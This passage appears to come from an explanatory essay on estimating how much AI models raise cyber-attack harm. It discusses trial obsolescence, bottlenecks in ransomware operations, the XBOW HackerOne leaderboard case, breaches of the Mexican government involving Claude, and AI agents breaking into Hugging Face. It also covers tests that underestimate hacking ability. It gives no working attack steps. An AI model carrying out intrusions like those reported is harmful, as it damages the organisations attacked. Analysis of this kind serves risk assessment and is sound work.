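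The two results are compatible, because the newer study compared what agents and people could do, and the models had changed. They show how quickly a trial can go out of date. A company that released an agent in June based on the first result would have been relying on evidence about a weaker kind of system. The lack of a significant effect also didn't prove that the effect was zero.

### Links in the chain

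The main objection to this evidence is that each study tests only one step between capability and harm. Tests on a simulated network can show whether a model could carry out an attack, and a trial can show whether it helps participants with a task. Neither shows whether criminals will choose the model, which victims they will pick or what those victims will lose.

Improving one step of an attack may not change the outcome much. In the ransomware model, doubling the chance of success doubles the harm. But suppose a gang has only enough people to negotiate with 12 victims a year. If AI lets it break into 24 companies, it may ignore half of them or settle for smaller ransoms, and the harm will rise less than the number of break-ins does. The uplift from better exploit code would then be much smaller in practice than in a laboratory, at least until the gang automated its negotiations too.

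*The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) makes a similar distinction between efficiency and effectiveness. In June 2025 an AI system called XBOW reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where people earn reputation by reporting vulnerabilities. XBOW had submitted close to 1,000 reports, but a security researcher who looked through its profile considered many of the vulnerabilities fairly basic. Maschmeyer infers that XBOW reached the top mainly by finding simple flaws in bulk. Such a system could still be dangerous for small companies with simple flaws, but its ranking is poor evidence that it could break into a well-defended company.

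He also compares the Mexican government breaches with an attack on the same government a month earlier, in which human hackers reportedly took more than 15 times as much data without AI. The comparison shows that a large theft isn't necessarily a sign of large uplift. However, gigabytes are a crude measure of harm, and a different group's success doesn't show what the attacker who used Claude could have done without it.

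Maschmeyer's broader claim, that AI has little to offer the most capable attackers, is harder to assess. He wrote in April 2026, before an AI company's agents broke into Hugging Face. That intrusion weakens any argument that models can't sustain a complex attack, but it doesn't show whether a skilled intelligence agency would do better with a model.

Tests can also underestimate a model's hacking ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly got stronger hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests found, by building better software around them. A low score therefore does not prove that a release is safe, and the lack of outcome data does not justify either ignoring benchmarks or trusting them.

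The argument for acting early is strongest when a precaution has few drawbacks or a release is irreversible. It is weaker when the precaution has serious drawbacks, such as keeping a useful tool from defenders, because the decision then depends on how much harm to expect. In the example above, the developer put the possible harm at $500 million. If it knew only that the possible harm was between $10 million and $2 billion, a range as wide as the one for ransomware, the expected harm would be anywhere from $1 million to $200 million, and the developer couldn't tell whether a restriction costing $20 million was worthwhile.
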